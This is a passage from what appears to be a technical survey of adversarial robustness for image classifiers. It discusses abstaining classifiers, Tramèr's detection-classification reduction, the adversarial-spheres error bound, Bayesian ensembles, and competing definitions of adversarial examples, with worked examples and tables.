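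There is a good case for tolerating this. Laidlaw (2019) points out in *Playing it Safe* that in many safety-critical uses, abstaining does less harm than giving a wrong answer. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that picks up what sounds like a request to text someone a sensitive message. The assistant can ask for confirmation if it is unsure, but may send the message to the wrong person if it is confidently wrong.

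The fallback has its own drawbacks, though. Chen and colleagues describe a self-driving system that abstains on a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a human to step in. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied classifiers paired with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget could have altered the answer. When the proof fails, the system abstains and passes the input to a fallback. They poisoned 1% of the training data so that a trigger placed in an input would make the certifier fail, which reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. Gal and Smith's adversary cannot interfere with training, but the harm is of the same kind, because a system can be nearly useless even when it gives no wrong answers.

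Several authors therefore put a price on refusal. In *ATRO* (2020) a wrong label costs 1 and a refusal costs a fixed amount c between 0 and ½. A coin toss between two classes costs ½ on average, so refusing would never pay at a higher price. Chen and colleagues instead let the cost depend on the size r of the change. Their step loss charges 1 for refusing any change up to a chosen fraction of the budget and nothing beyond it. Their ramp loss is

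cost(r) = (1 − r/ρ)^t

which falls from 1 for an unchanged input to 0 at the full budget. The adversary picks whichever change costs the model most. For the one-dimensional model with ρ = 0.2, the average cost per valid input depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule for refusing a changed input | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Free, as in Gal and Smith | 0 |
| Fixed cost, as in *ATRO*, with c = 0.3 | 0.13 |
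| Ramp loss of Chen and colleagues, with t = 1 | 0.15 |
| Counts as an error | 0.43 |

Trained networks show the same sensitivity. Chen and colleagues tested CCAT, a method that trains a network so that a confidence threshold can screen out attacks. On MNIST with ρ = 0.3, its average loss was 0.168 when refusals were penalised only for unchanged inputs. When refusals were also penalised for inputs changed by up to 0.015, the loss rose to 0.926. Their own method refuses an input if a search nearby finds a different predicted class, and its loss was 0.039 under both rules. A classifier with a "don't know" option therefore need not refuse barely changed inputs, but a definition that does not count refusals cannot distinguish the two methods on this point.

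### What the option to refuse is worth

Noticing that an input is suspicious seems easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if running time is ignored, the best detector can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as the best classifier can.

Call a classifier robust with rejection at distance ρ on an input x if it gives x the correct label y, and gives every input within ρ of x either the label y or a refusal. Suppose a classifier achieves this on 90% of valid inputs. Tramèr uses it to build a second classifier, which never refuses. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the second classifier works as follows:

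1. Run the original classifier on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search the inputs within ρ/2 of x̂ for one that the original classifier accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

The new classifier is robust at distance ρ/2 on at least the same 90% of inputs. Let x be one of these inputs, and let x̂ lie within ρ/2 of x. If the original classifier labels x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ρ of x. If it refuses x̂, the search will find an accepted input, because x is accepted and lies within ρ/2 of x̂. Any accepted input x′ that the search finds is within ρ/2 of x̂ and hence within ρ of x, so its label is also y.

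Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result is not a valid message, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message. Reviewers of a 2018 paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, describe a result with the same factor of two, in which a classifier with robustness r against changes that stay within the data distribution yields one with robustness r/2 against all changes.

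The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that never refuses and is robust at ρ/2 can be modified to refuse any input that has a differently labelled input within ρ/2. If the modified classifier accepted some x̂ within ρ of x and gave it a wrong label, the original classifier would give that same wrong label to every input within ρ/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x̂ and x. But the midpoint is also within ρ/2 of x, where the original classifier's labels are correct.

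The reverse construction may refuse inputs that have barely changed. Chen and colleagues analysed narrower bands of refusal. Suppose a classifier is accurate and every valid input lies at least 3ρ/4 from its decision boundary. If it refuses every input within ρ/4 of the boundary, it still answers correctly after any change of up to ρ/2, and either answers correctly or refuses after any change of up to ρ. A narrower band causes fewer refusals of slightly changed inputs but requires the data to lie farther from the boundary.

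Tramèr's reduction applies directly to Gal and Smith's definition. Suppose a model has no confident flips within ρ and is confidently correct on 90% of valid inputs. The model is robust with rejection on those inputs, so the reduction turns it into a classifier without a "don't know" option that is correct on at least 90% of inputs under any change up to ρ/2. A definition that allows "don't know" but requires coverage is therefore nearly as demanding as one that forbids "don't know". Without coverage, the reduction guarantees almost nothing, because every valid input the model refuses to classify counts as a failure even before it is changed.

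The bird-or-bicycle contest of Brown and colleagues, for example, has an 80% requirement on clean pictures. For a small enough distance ρ, every picture within ρ of a clean one has the same unanimous human label as the clean one. A model that met the requirement and made no confident mistakes would then yield a classifier that never abstains and is right on at least 80% of clean pictures under any change of up to ρ/2.

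The one-dimensional example shows that the factor of two can be exact. The classes are 0.4 apart, so a model that accepted only valid inputs would be robust with rejection at any distance below 0.4. The constructed classifier is robust at any distance below 0.2. No classifier without rejection can be robust at 0.2, because the point 0.5 is 0.2 away from both classes.

The constructed classifier is too slow to use with a deep network in practice, because step 2 requires searching a ball in thousands of dimensions. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data limits robust classification more than computation does. Standard robust training, which trains a network on attacked images, already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. On this view, a claim about a detector deserves as much suspicion as the claim about a classifier that it implies.

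Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies 75% at 1.45 without rejection, where the best classifier reached 30%. Another had a reported robust accuracy of at least 74% on MNIST at a distance of 8.9. That is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often substitute a different digit. Most of the 14 evaluations used fixed attacks instead of attacks designed to beat the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. Proven robustness figures fit the factor of two closely. A certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 in the max norm, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

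The reduction requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, where size is usually measured by the patch's area. It also does not cover garbage examples, because it applies only to inputs near valid ones.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove a related equivalence that does preserve running time. Their attacker may submit any input but has limited computing power and data. They compare detection, where the defender flags inputs on which the model errs, with mitigation, where the defender may also give a fresh answer. For classification, a defender who can mitigate can also detect, by flagging any input on which the fresh answer differs from the model's. This works because each input has only one correct label. When a model generates text,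 two good answers can differ, and under standard cryptographic assumptions Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task where the defender can mitigate but not detect. Their mitigating defender may still flag inputs, so their result does not remove the "don't know" option as Tramèr's does.

### Whether anyone could check the conditions

A definition that lets a classifier answer "don't know" is demanding only if it also requires coverage, and in Gal and Smith's theorem coverage comes from the network's invariances. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, object that it is unclear how to check the invariance condition, since that would mean verifying that the architecture respects every symmetry of the data. Gal and Smith had already acknowledged that the invariances of real data are very hard to define, and that a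 network lacking one of them might wrongly reject valid inputs.

Gal and Smith instead offered the indirect evidence that networks have both low error and low uncertainty on test images. Low error alone does not establish coverage, but low uncertainty is adequate evidence for it. Coverage is an average over valid inputs, so a random sample can estimate it without a list of symmetries. If a model answered confidently on all 10,000 MNIST test digits, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it has low confidence on fewer than about 0.03% of digits drawn in the same way.

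The objection also does not overturn the theorem's main conclusion. Gal and Smith note that an idealised BNN with no built-in invariances has no adversarial examples either. It outputs "don't know" on most valid inputs. A missing invariance therefore makes the model less useful but does not cause a confident change of label.

The assumption that each input has only one label is easier to relax. Gal and Smith suggest adapting the proof to use mutual information instead of entropy, so that the output for an ambiguous digit could be split between labels without the digit counting as unfamiliar. They needed an allowance like this themselves, because some of the synthetic digits in one of their experiments are ambiguous.

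Sampling is much weaker evidence for the uncertainty condition, which allows no exceptions outside the balls. Gal and Smith concluded that the main difficulty with practical BNNs is approximate inference rather than coverage, because approximate inference does not make uncertainty rise fast enough away from the data. Feng and colleagues later re-examined the evidence for robust BNNs, including the evidence from Gal and Smith and from Carbone and colleagues, by inspecting the published code and running their own evaluations.

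## Two concentric spheres: a test where the data manifold is known

Gal and Smith's conditions are hard to check for photographs, but in the spheres problem of Gilmer and colleagues, the valid inputs and the changes that preserve their labels are known exactly. The valid inputs form two spheres centred on the origin in 500-dimensional space. Points on the inner sphere (radius 1) belong to class 0, and points on the outer sphere (radius 1.3) belong to class 1. Half of the data comes from each sphere, spread evenly over its surface. The label depends only on an input's length, so every rotation about the origin preserves it.

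### An accurate network with errors on the spheres

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Training used 50 million random points. The network then classified 10 million new points from each sphere without a single error, and Gilmer and colleagues put its error rate below one in ten million. (Strictly, 20 million correct answers only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.5 in ten million.)

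They then searched for errors on the spheres themselves, starting each search at a random point and taking up to 1,000 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's loss. After each step they rescaled the point to its original length, so it stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. From typical starting points on the inner sphere, the search reached an error at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. *Distance Learner* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same radii and also found adversarial examples for a model with no observed test errors.

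These errors are valid inputs with an undisputed label, so they count under all three labelling conventions. They also show that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold. The network also had garbage examples, since it confidently assigned some points of length greater than 2 to the inner sphere.

A plane through the origin cuts the two spheres in two circles. On a randomly chosen plane, the network's decision boundary was close to a circle midway between them. On a plane through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. Random test points almost never lie near such a plane. In experiments with 10 to 90 dimensions, the search found no errors after enough training, but in 100 dimensions the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

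### The cap bound

Gilmer and colleagues proved that nearby errors are unavoidable on this manifold for any model with a small but positive error rate. Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, and let μ be the fraction of the sphere that E covers. The proof compares E with a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut.

For any distance r, a cap has fewer points within r of it than any other set of the same size. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) states this isoperimetric inequality for small error sets. Since a cap leaves the most points farther than r away for every r, it has the greatest average distance from a random point. The average distance to a cap is therefore an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error for any model with the same error rate.

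To calculate it, measure height along the axis through the cap's pole. The 500 squared coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1, so each is 1/500 on average. In high dimensions a single coordinate follows almost exactly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, where n is the dimension. For n = 500 that is 0.045, so nearly every point lies close to the equator, whichever pole one chooses. A cap that fills a fraction μ of the sphere must start at the height that a fraction μ of points exceed. A typical point has a height near zero, which gives

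average distance to an error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of one in a million, Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is 4.75, and 4.75/√500 is about 0.21. Two random points on the inner sphere are about √2 = 1.41 apart, because their directions are almost perpendicular. An error 0.21 away is also closer than the outer sphere, which is 0.3 away.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest possible average distance to an error, n = 500 |
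|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.25 |
| 1 in 10²¹ | 0.43 |

In three dimensions, a cap that fills 1% of the sphere starts at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it. In 500 dimensions, a 1% cap starts at a height of 0.10. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the strength of this crowding. In 500 dimensions, all but about 3 in 100,000 points lie within 0.2 of any set that fills half the sphere.

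On this manifold, only an error rate of exactly zero removes nearby errors. Doubling the distance to them from 0.21 would require reducing the error rate from one in a million to about one in 10²¹, which no realistic amount of random testing could certify. The bound still allows robustness at smaller budgets. If a model's errors filled one millionth of the sphere and all lay in a single cap, an adversary with a budget of 0.1 could reach them from fewer than 1% of points.

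Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, with three architectures and five training-set sizes, and compared error rate with average distance to the nearest error at several stages of training. The distance was always near the largest possible for the observed error rate, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. Rearranging the same number of errors would therefore hardly have increased it.

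Real images are less evenly spread than points on a sphere, so the bound doesn't transfer directly. Gilmer and colleagues showed this for MNIST with an artificial error set, made by cutting off 1% of the digits along the direction in which the images vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3, while a robustly trained network with an error rate of 1.4% had a distance of about 5. On MNIST, a network's errors can therefore be farther from the digits without being less frequent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

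### How a model can be accurate for the wrong reason

The bound leaves open why training stops short of zero error, and a simpler network helps to explain it. Gilmer and colleagues used one whose hidden units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the input x into z, it assigns x to the outer sphere if

a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

and to the inner sphere otherwise. The decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The network makes no errors on either sphere exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. If a coefficient is greater than 1, for example, the network gets the inner-sphere point on that axis wrong.

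This network reached a perfect solution when trained on 50 million points, and it had no adversarial examples. When trained on one million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the allowed range.

This can happen, for example, in a made-up model where half of the 500 coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so that all of them are wrong. A random inner point has its squared length spread almost evenly over the two halves, so its sum is about 0.8. For a random outer point the sum is about 1.69 × 0.8 = 1.35, and the model classifies both points correctly. By the normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use, it misclassifies about one inner point in a trillion. But an inner point with three quarters of its squared length on the 1.2 half has a sum of exactly 1, and a typical inner point needs to move only 0.26 to reach such a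 point.

Training does little to correct such coefficients, because it minimises the average loss and their effects cancel on average. Gilmer and colleagues confirmed this by starting the network at a perfect solution. Further training lowered the average loss, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again.

A coefficient can be zero, in which case the model does not use part of the input. By the same approximation, a model in 2,000 dimensions could leave 62% of the coordinates unused and still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed on-sphere errors by hand for a classifier of this kind. They took a point on the outer sphere, shrank the coordinates the classifier uses until the classifier assigned the point to the inner sphere, and enlarged the unused coordinates to restore the point's original length.

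Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, considered an attacker who doesn't know the coefficients of a quadratic network and can only submit inputs and read off the labels. They argue that this attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the dimension to do half as well as one who knows the network completely. In 500 dimensions this isn't much protection, since an attacker can easily make a few hundred or even a few thousand queries.

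### Errors next to the training points

A model with low test error can be wrong even close to its own training data. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained a very wide ReLU network to distinguish spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They used training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and test error fell steadily as the training set grew. They then moved every training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere, a distance of 0.1, and the network misclassified all of the moved points.

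These are errors of excessive invariance. The network gives each moved point the same label as the training point it came from, so Gal and Smith's definition does not include these errors.

*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) explains the effect for infinitely wide ReLU networks in which only the output layer has a bias (an added constant). Moving a point to the other sphere multiplies the network's output by the ratio of the radii and then adds a fixed amount, which grows with the size of the training set and the output bias. Multiplying by a positive ratio cannot change the output's sign, so only the added amount can. The network gets every moved training point wrong until that amount is large enough, and then gets them all right. Experiments in 100 dimensions showed the predicted sudden jumps. The effect is thus partly an artifact of how these networks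 are built, whereas the cap bound applies to every model.

### What invariance and uncertainty each contribute

Gal and Smith avoid the cap bound by making the error rate exactly zero. A rotation-invariant model gives the same answer everywhere on a sphere, so one training point per sphere is enough. In the quadratic network, rotation invariance forces all 500 coefficients to be equal, which leaves one number to learn.

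That removes on-sphere errors, but it has no effect on garbage examples. Gal and Smith compare several idealised models on the spheres, all with finite training sets:

| Idealised model | On-sphere errors | Garbage examples | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | possible | possible | nearly, but some confident answers are wrong |
| Rotation-invariant network | none | possible | yes |
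| BNN without invariances | none | none | no, low |
| Rotation-invariant BNN | none | none | yes |
| Nearest neighbour with a distance threshold | none | none | no, low |

The coverage entry for the plain network comes from the experiment by Gilmer and colleagues. Their network had an average test loss below one billionth, so it must have been confident almost everywhere on the spheres.

A rotation-invariant model's output depends only on the length of the input, and the training points have lengths 1 and 1.3. A plain network of this kind may have any output at length 5, because training doesn't constrain it there. A rotation-invariant BNN can behave like the one-dimensional model described earlier, with all distances multiplied by 0.3. With ε = 0.1, it is then confident for lengths between 0.97 and 1.03 and between 1.27 and 1.33. Moving along a sphere never changes its answer. Moving off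 the sphere by a little more than 0.03 changes the answer to "don't know", and flipping a confident answer takes a move of more than 0.24.

The entries for the two BNNs assume that the members disagree away from the training data. Gal and Smith expect the same pattern from suitable RBF networks, which would have low coverage without rotation invariance and full coverage with it.

Nearest neighbour can have extremely low coverage. To avoid errors, its threshold must be below 0.3, or the region around an inner training point would reach the outer sphere. But in 500 dimensions, only about 10⁻²⁶⁵ of the inner sphere lies within 0.3 of a given point, so even fifty million training points would cover practically none of it. Removing the threshold makes things worse. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* that a point on the outer sphere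 is usually closer to inner training points than to other outer ones. The typical distances are 1.64 and 1.84, so the classifier assigns most of the outer sphere to the wrong class.

Building in rotation invariance is a legitimate answer, but knowing that only length matters nearly solves the problem. Garg and colleagues show that a method can do well without this knowledge being built in. They link two points if the distance between them is below a threshold slightly above 1.41. Inner points then nearly all link to each other, while outer points stay isolated, and a simple classifier can use this difference. With radii of 1 and 1.3, the classifier resists changes of up to 0.0375 except on a fraction of inputs that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This is consistent with the cap bound, which allows errors to be a fixed distance away when the error rate is that small.

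### Bekasov and Murray's test of Bayesian averaging

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tested whether averaging over many fitted models removes confident on-sphere errors in practice. They used 1,000 training points in 500 dimensions and a simple model, logistic regression on the squared coordinates. It computes a weighted sum of x₁², …, x₅₀₀² and converts it to a probability. The model can represent the correct boundary, since equal weights give a sphere.

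Bekasov and Murray compared four main ways of fitting the weights. The first keeps the single best fit. Bootstrapping averages 1,000 models, each trained on a random resample of the training set. Monte Carlo sampling averages 1,000 weight settings drawn from the Bayesian posterior. The last method also samples, but with a prior under which all the weights scatter around a common value, as the symmetry of the problem suggests. For each method, they measured the average probability of the true class on 100,000 valid points. They also searched the spheres for the point with the highest probability of the wrong class.

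| Method | Average confidence on valid points | Worst wrong-class probability found | Coverage at ε = 0.1, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 1.000 | 0.999 | 99.5% |
| Bootstrap | 1.000 | 0.961 | 99.5% |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 75% |
| Sampling, symmetry-aware prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 99.5% |

The last column gives the minimum coverage, calculated from the averages. Every valid point without a confident correct answer falls short of probability 1 by at least 0.1, so if the average shortfall is 0.024, at most about a quarter of valid points can lack such an answer. The true coverage may be much higher.

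At ε = 0.1, the single best fit and the bootstrap both have on-sphere adversarial examples, even though the single fit's error rate on valid points was below 10⁻⁵. Penalising large weights did not help, and Bekasov and Murray note that it works against the correct solution, which requires large weights to make confident predictions. Both sampling methods output "don't know" at the worst point the search found, though a better search might find a worse one.

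The bootstrap also averages over many models, but it fails because its members share the same mistakes. When Bekasov and Murray trained a fresh bootstrap ensemble, it still gave the adversarial points found for the first one a wrong-class probability of 0.957. With Monte Carlo sampling, a fresh set of samples reduced the figure from 0.558 to 0.205, which suggests that the search for adversarial points had mostly exploited the particular 1,000 samples.

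Bekasov and Murray also tried the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution fitted around its peak. The worst wrong-class probability was 0.499, lower than with ordinary sampling, but the average confidence on valid points was only 0.501, which means the model gave the two classes almost equal probability.

Ordinary sampling did better on coverage than Gal and Smith's comparison predicts for a BNN without invariances, probably because this model has some. It squares the coordinates, so its output doesn't depend on their signs, and each training point also stands for its 2⁵⁰⁰ mirror images. The symmetry-aware prior adds a preference for nearly equal weights and brings the average confidence back to 1.000. Coverage is still not quite complete, because the true class has a probability of only 0.659 at the worst point found, which is a "don't know".

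Bekasov and Murray searched only on the spheres, so they did not test for garbage examples. This model should have many. Along any line outwards from the origin, each member's score is a constant plus a multiple of the squared distance from the origin. If a member classifies the points at distances 1 and 1.3 correctly, its score rises through zero between them and keeps rising. If its scores at those two points are equal and opposite, its score at distance 10 is nearly 300 times its score on the outer sphere. Nearly all the members classify both points correctly on a typical line, so they agree at distance 10, and their average confidently assigns the point there to the outer sphere.

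## Definitions that use a true label, on and off the data manifold

On the two spheres, errors are unambiguous because every valid point has a known label, and moving along a sphere never changes it. In most classification problems, a small change can move an input across a true class boundary or to a point where no label applies. Definitions that use true labels treat these cases differently.

### What the model's answer is compared with

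*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts existing definitions by what they compare with the model's prediction h(x′) on a perturbed input x′. The error-region definition uses the perturbed input's true label c(x′), the prediction-change definition uses the model's prediction h(x) on the original input, and the corrupted-instance definition uses the original input's true label c(x). Under each definition, an original input x is vulnerable if some x′ within the budget ρ gives a mismatch.

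For example, let x be spread evenly over [0, 1], and let the true label switch from 0 to 1 at 0.5. A model that switches at 0.6 is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6, which is 10% of inputs. With ρ = 0.05, the definitions disagree about three of the four stretches of the line near these errors, or about why they count:

| Original x | Effect of a change of up to 0.05 | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
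|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45–0.50 | can change the true label, but not the prediction | yes | no | no |
| 0.50–0.55 | none needed, as the model is already wrong | yes | no | yes |
| 0.55–0.60 | can correct a wrong prediction | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.60–0.65 | can turn a right prediction into a wrong one | yes | yes | yes |
| Share of all inputs | | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Only the inputs from 0.60 to 0.65 are adversarial examples in the usual sense. For half of the inputs that count under the prediction-change definition, the perturbation would correct the model's mistake. The error-region definition adds the inputs from 0.45 to 0.50, where a perturbation changes the true label but not the model's prediction. These are the errors of excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues described.

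If the model also switches at 0.5, then h = c, and the vulnerable share is 0 under the error-region definition because there are no errors to reach. The share is 0.10 under each of the other two definitions, because every input between 0.45 and 0.55 can cross the boundary. Whether a perfect classifier has adversarial examples therefore depends on the definition. Diochnos and colleagues use the error region by default, and regard the other two as possible approximations when the true label of x′ is unknown.

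A perfect classifier that is always confident also fails here under Gal and Smith's version of prediction change. It would pass if it answered "don't know" between 0.475 and 0.525, since no change of up to 0.05 could then flip a confident answer, but this would reduce its coverage by 5%.

The differences between these definitions are easy to bound. Prediction change and corrupted instance agree wherever the model classifies x correctly, so the shares of inputs they count as vulnerable differ by at most the error rate. Error region and corrupted instance agree wherever the true label is constant within ρ of x, so their shares differ by at most the share of inputs within ρ of a true class boundary. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* therefore treats all three as nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small changes. This is reasonable for photographs.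 Szegedy and colleagues' attack worked on every image they tried, and an error rate of a few per cent hardly affects such a result.

### A case where they disagree widely

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on 100-bit strings, with every string equally likely, and measured the size of a change by the number of bits flipped. The true label is 1 if certain relevant bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Their learner starts by predicting 1 only when all 100 bits are 1. For each training string with label 1, it drops the requirement for every bit that is 0 in that string. They trained it on 7,232 random strings and measured its robustness, the average number of flips needed to reach an adversarial input.

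Suppose that 20 bits are relevant. Only about one string in a million then has label 1, so the training data almost never contains one and the learner keeps its original rule. That rule almost always outputs 0 and is almost always right. To make it output 1, an adversary has to turn on every bit that is 0, which takes about 50 flips, so robustness is about 50 under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But in a typical string about ten of the 20 relevant bits are 0, and turning on only those changes the true label to 1 while the model still outputs 0, so error-region robustness is about 10.

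When at most eight bits were relevant, the learner found the exact rule, so its error-region robustness was infinite. Under the prediction-change definition, robustness is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), where |h| is the number of bits in the model's rule, so a perfect eight-bit rule scores about 4. A model that has learned nothing scores more than ten times as high under this definition.

The error-region definition ranks these two models correctly. But ten flips matter when they change the true label, and many people would call the resulting mistake an ordinary error on a different input.

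Diochnos and colleagues also proved a limit for every classifier on uniformly distributed bit strings, again under the error-region definition. If the error rate is 1%, then for long strings an adversary who may flip about 1.17√n bits can raise it to 50%, and one who may flip 2.34√n can raise it to 99%. For n = 10,000, that is 117 and 234 bits. The argument resembles the cap bound for the spheres. The hardest error set to reach consists of the strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones has a standard deviation of √n/2, and the lowest 1% of strings lie at least 2.33 standard deviations, or about 1.17√n, below the mean. The limit doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors.

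### Requiring the true label to stay the same

A stricter definition, which Diochnos and colleagues describe but do not study, requires the model's answer on x′ to differ from both c(x) and c(x′). With two classes, this means the true label has stayed the same and the model is wrong about x′. On the line, the vulnerable share is 0.15 for the model that switches at 0.6 and 0 for the perfect one. One version of this definition also subtracts the ordinary error rate, which leaves 0.05 for the first model. This is the size of the one stretch where a small change makes a correct answer wrong without changing the true label.

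Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give a version for labels that are a matter of probability. Let x have label y, and let p be the data distribution. A changed input x′ on the data manifold is adversarial if

h(x′) ≠ y, but p(y|x′) > p(y′|x′) for every other label y′

If an altered image of a 5 is still a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4, the model is wrong to call it a 6. If the probabilities are reversed, the adversary has changed the true label, and the image does not count as an adversarial example.

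Stutz and colleagues used this condition to criticise a theoretical argument by Tsipras and colleagues, who had constructed a data set on which no model can be both accurate and robust. The objection is that the adversary in that argument may change the true label. The line example shows how this can produce a conflict. Keep the true boundary at 0.5 and ρ at 0.05, but suppose that 5% of inputs lie between 0.40 and 0.45, 5% between 0.45 and 0.50, and 15% between 0.50 and 0.55. Compare the perfect model with one that switches at 0.45:

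| Measure | Perfect model | Model switching at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 0% | 5% |
| Vulnerable, corrupted instance | 20% | 10% |
| Vulnerable, error region | 0% | 25% |
| Vulnerable, condition of Stutz and colleagues | 0% | 10% |

Making the model less accurate halves the vulnerable share under the corrupted-instance definition, but accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this way under the other two definitions. The objection does not explain why training on attacked images makes networks less accurate in practice. Stutz and colleagues attribute that loss to a harder learning problem, and found that robust training could match the accuracy of normal training with roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

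### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues built a data set with a known manifold, called FONTS, to separate errors on the manifold from errors off it. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. A program called a decoder generates each image from a short list of numbers called the latent code. An on-manifold attack changes the code and decodes the result, while a regular attack changes the pixels directly, here by up to 0.3 in the max norm. The manifold is unknown for handwritten characters, clothes and faces, so they trained a separate generative model for each class to approximate it.

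The regular attacks left the manifold. Stutz and colleagues looked for the closest valid image to each attacked letter and almost always found the original, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold. Most directions are nearly at right angles to a manifold whose codimension is in the hundreds. On-manifold examples also existed but were significantly harder to find. They involved recognisable changes, such as a missing tail on an 8 or a missing collar on a pullover, whereas the regular attacks looked like noise.

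Stutz and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, but the success rate of regular attacks barely changed. They concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, and that robustness to regular attacks is largely independent of generalisation for a given architecture and training method. In line with the first conclusion, training on the hardest on-manifold variants of each image reduced test error, especially when there were few training images.

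The word "essentially" matters in that conclusion because test error and on-manifold robustness may improve together without low test error ensuring high robustness. The network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the spheres had near-perfect test accuracy but still had on-sphere errors close to typical points.

The two halves of the experiment also use different definitions. There are no data off the manifold, so p(y|x′) is undefined there and the condition about true labels cannot apply. For regular attacks, Stutz and colleagues instead use the corrupted-instance definition and rely on the small budget to preserve the label.

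### Squiggles and excusable errors

A separate generator for each class keeps the label fixed only if the classes do not overlap, but a handwritten 1 can be identical to a 7. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) raised this point and designed a problem where a program can compute the true label of every valid image. Each image is a 60 × 60 drawing of a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, a latent code of 1,200 numbers determines the curve. When an adversary changes the code, the program recomputes the label, so the on-manifold test uses the error-region definition.

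Kindermans and Staats trained a standard image network on about 66 million curves without ever repeating one. They then attacked it in the Euclidean norm, either through the pixels or through the latent code:

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 98.75% |
| Normal | pixels, ρ = 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Normal | latent code, ρ = 0.075 | 94.8% |
| With noise added to the pixels | pixels, ρ = 0.15 | 92.84% |

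Confining the search to the manifold reduced the error rate from 87% to about 5%. The comparison is rough because the two budgets measure distances in different spaces. The 5% figure is for a latent budget of 0.075, which caused the most errors of the nine values between 0.01875 and 4.8 that Kindermans and Staats tried.

Accuracy recovered at larger latent budgets because bigger changes often altered the true label or made the curve easier to judge. But a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the true share of vulnerable curves cannot fall as the budget grows. The search must therefore have missed some errors at the larger budgets. Against a perfect on-manifold adversary with a budget of at least 0.075, the network's accuracy would be at most 94.8%.

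Most of the remaining errors look ambiguous to a person, for instance because the curve barely touches itself or narrowly misses. Kindermans and Staats measured difficulty by estimating how far each latent code was from the nearest code with a different true label. They guided this search with a second network, trained on another family of curves, so that the estimate would be less likely to share the first network's mistakes. About 6% of ordinary curves were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the curves that the network misclassified without any attack. On-manifold adversarial errors were closer to the boundary than typical curves but farther from it than ordinary mistakes. Pixel attacks on the normally trained network succeeded at all distances, including on curves with large and obvious crossings, and Kindermans and Staats consider those errors inexcusable.

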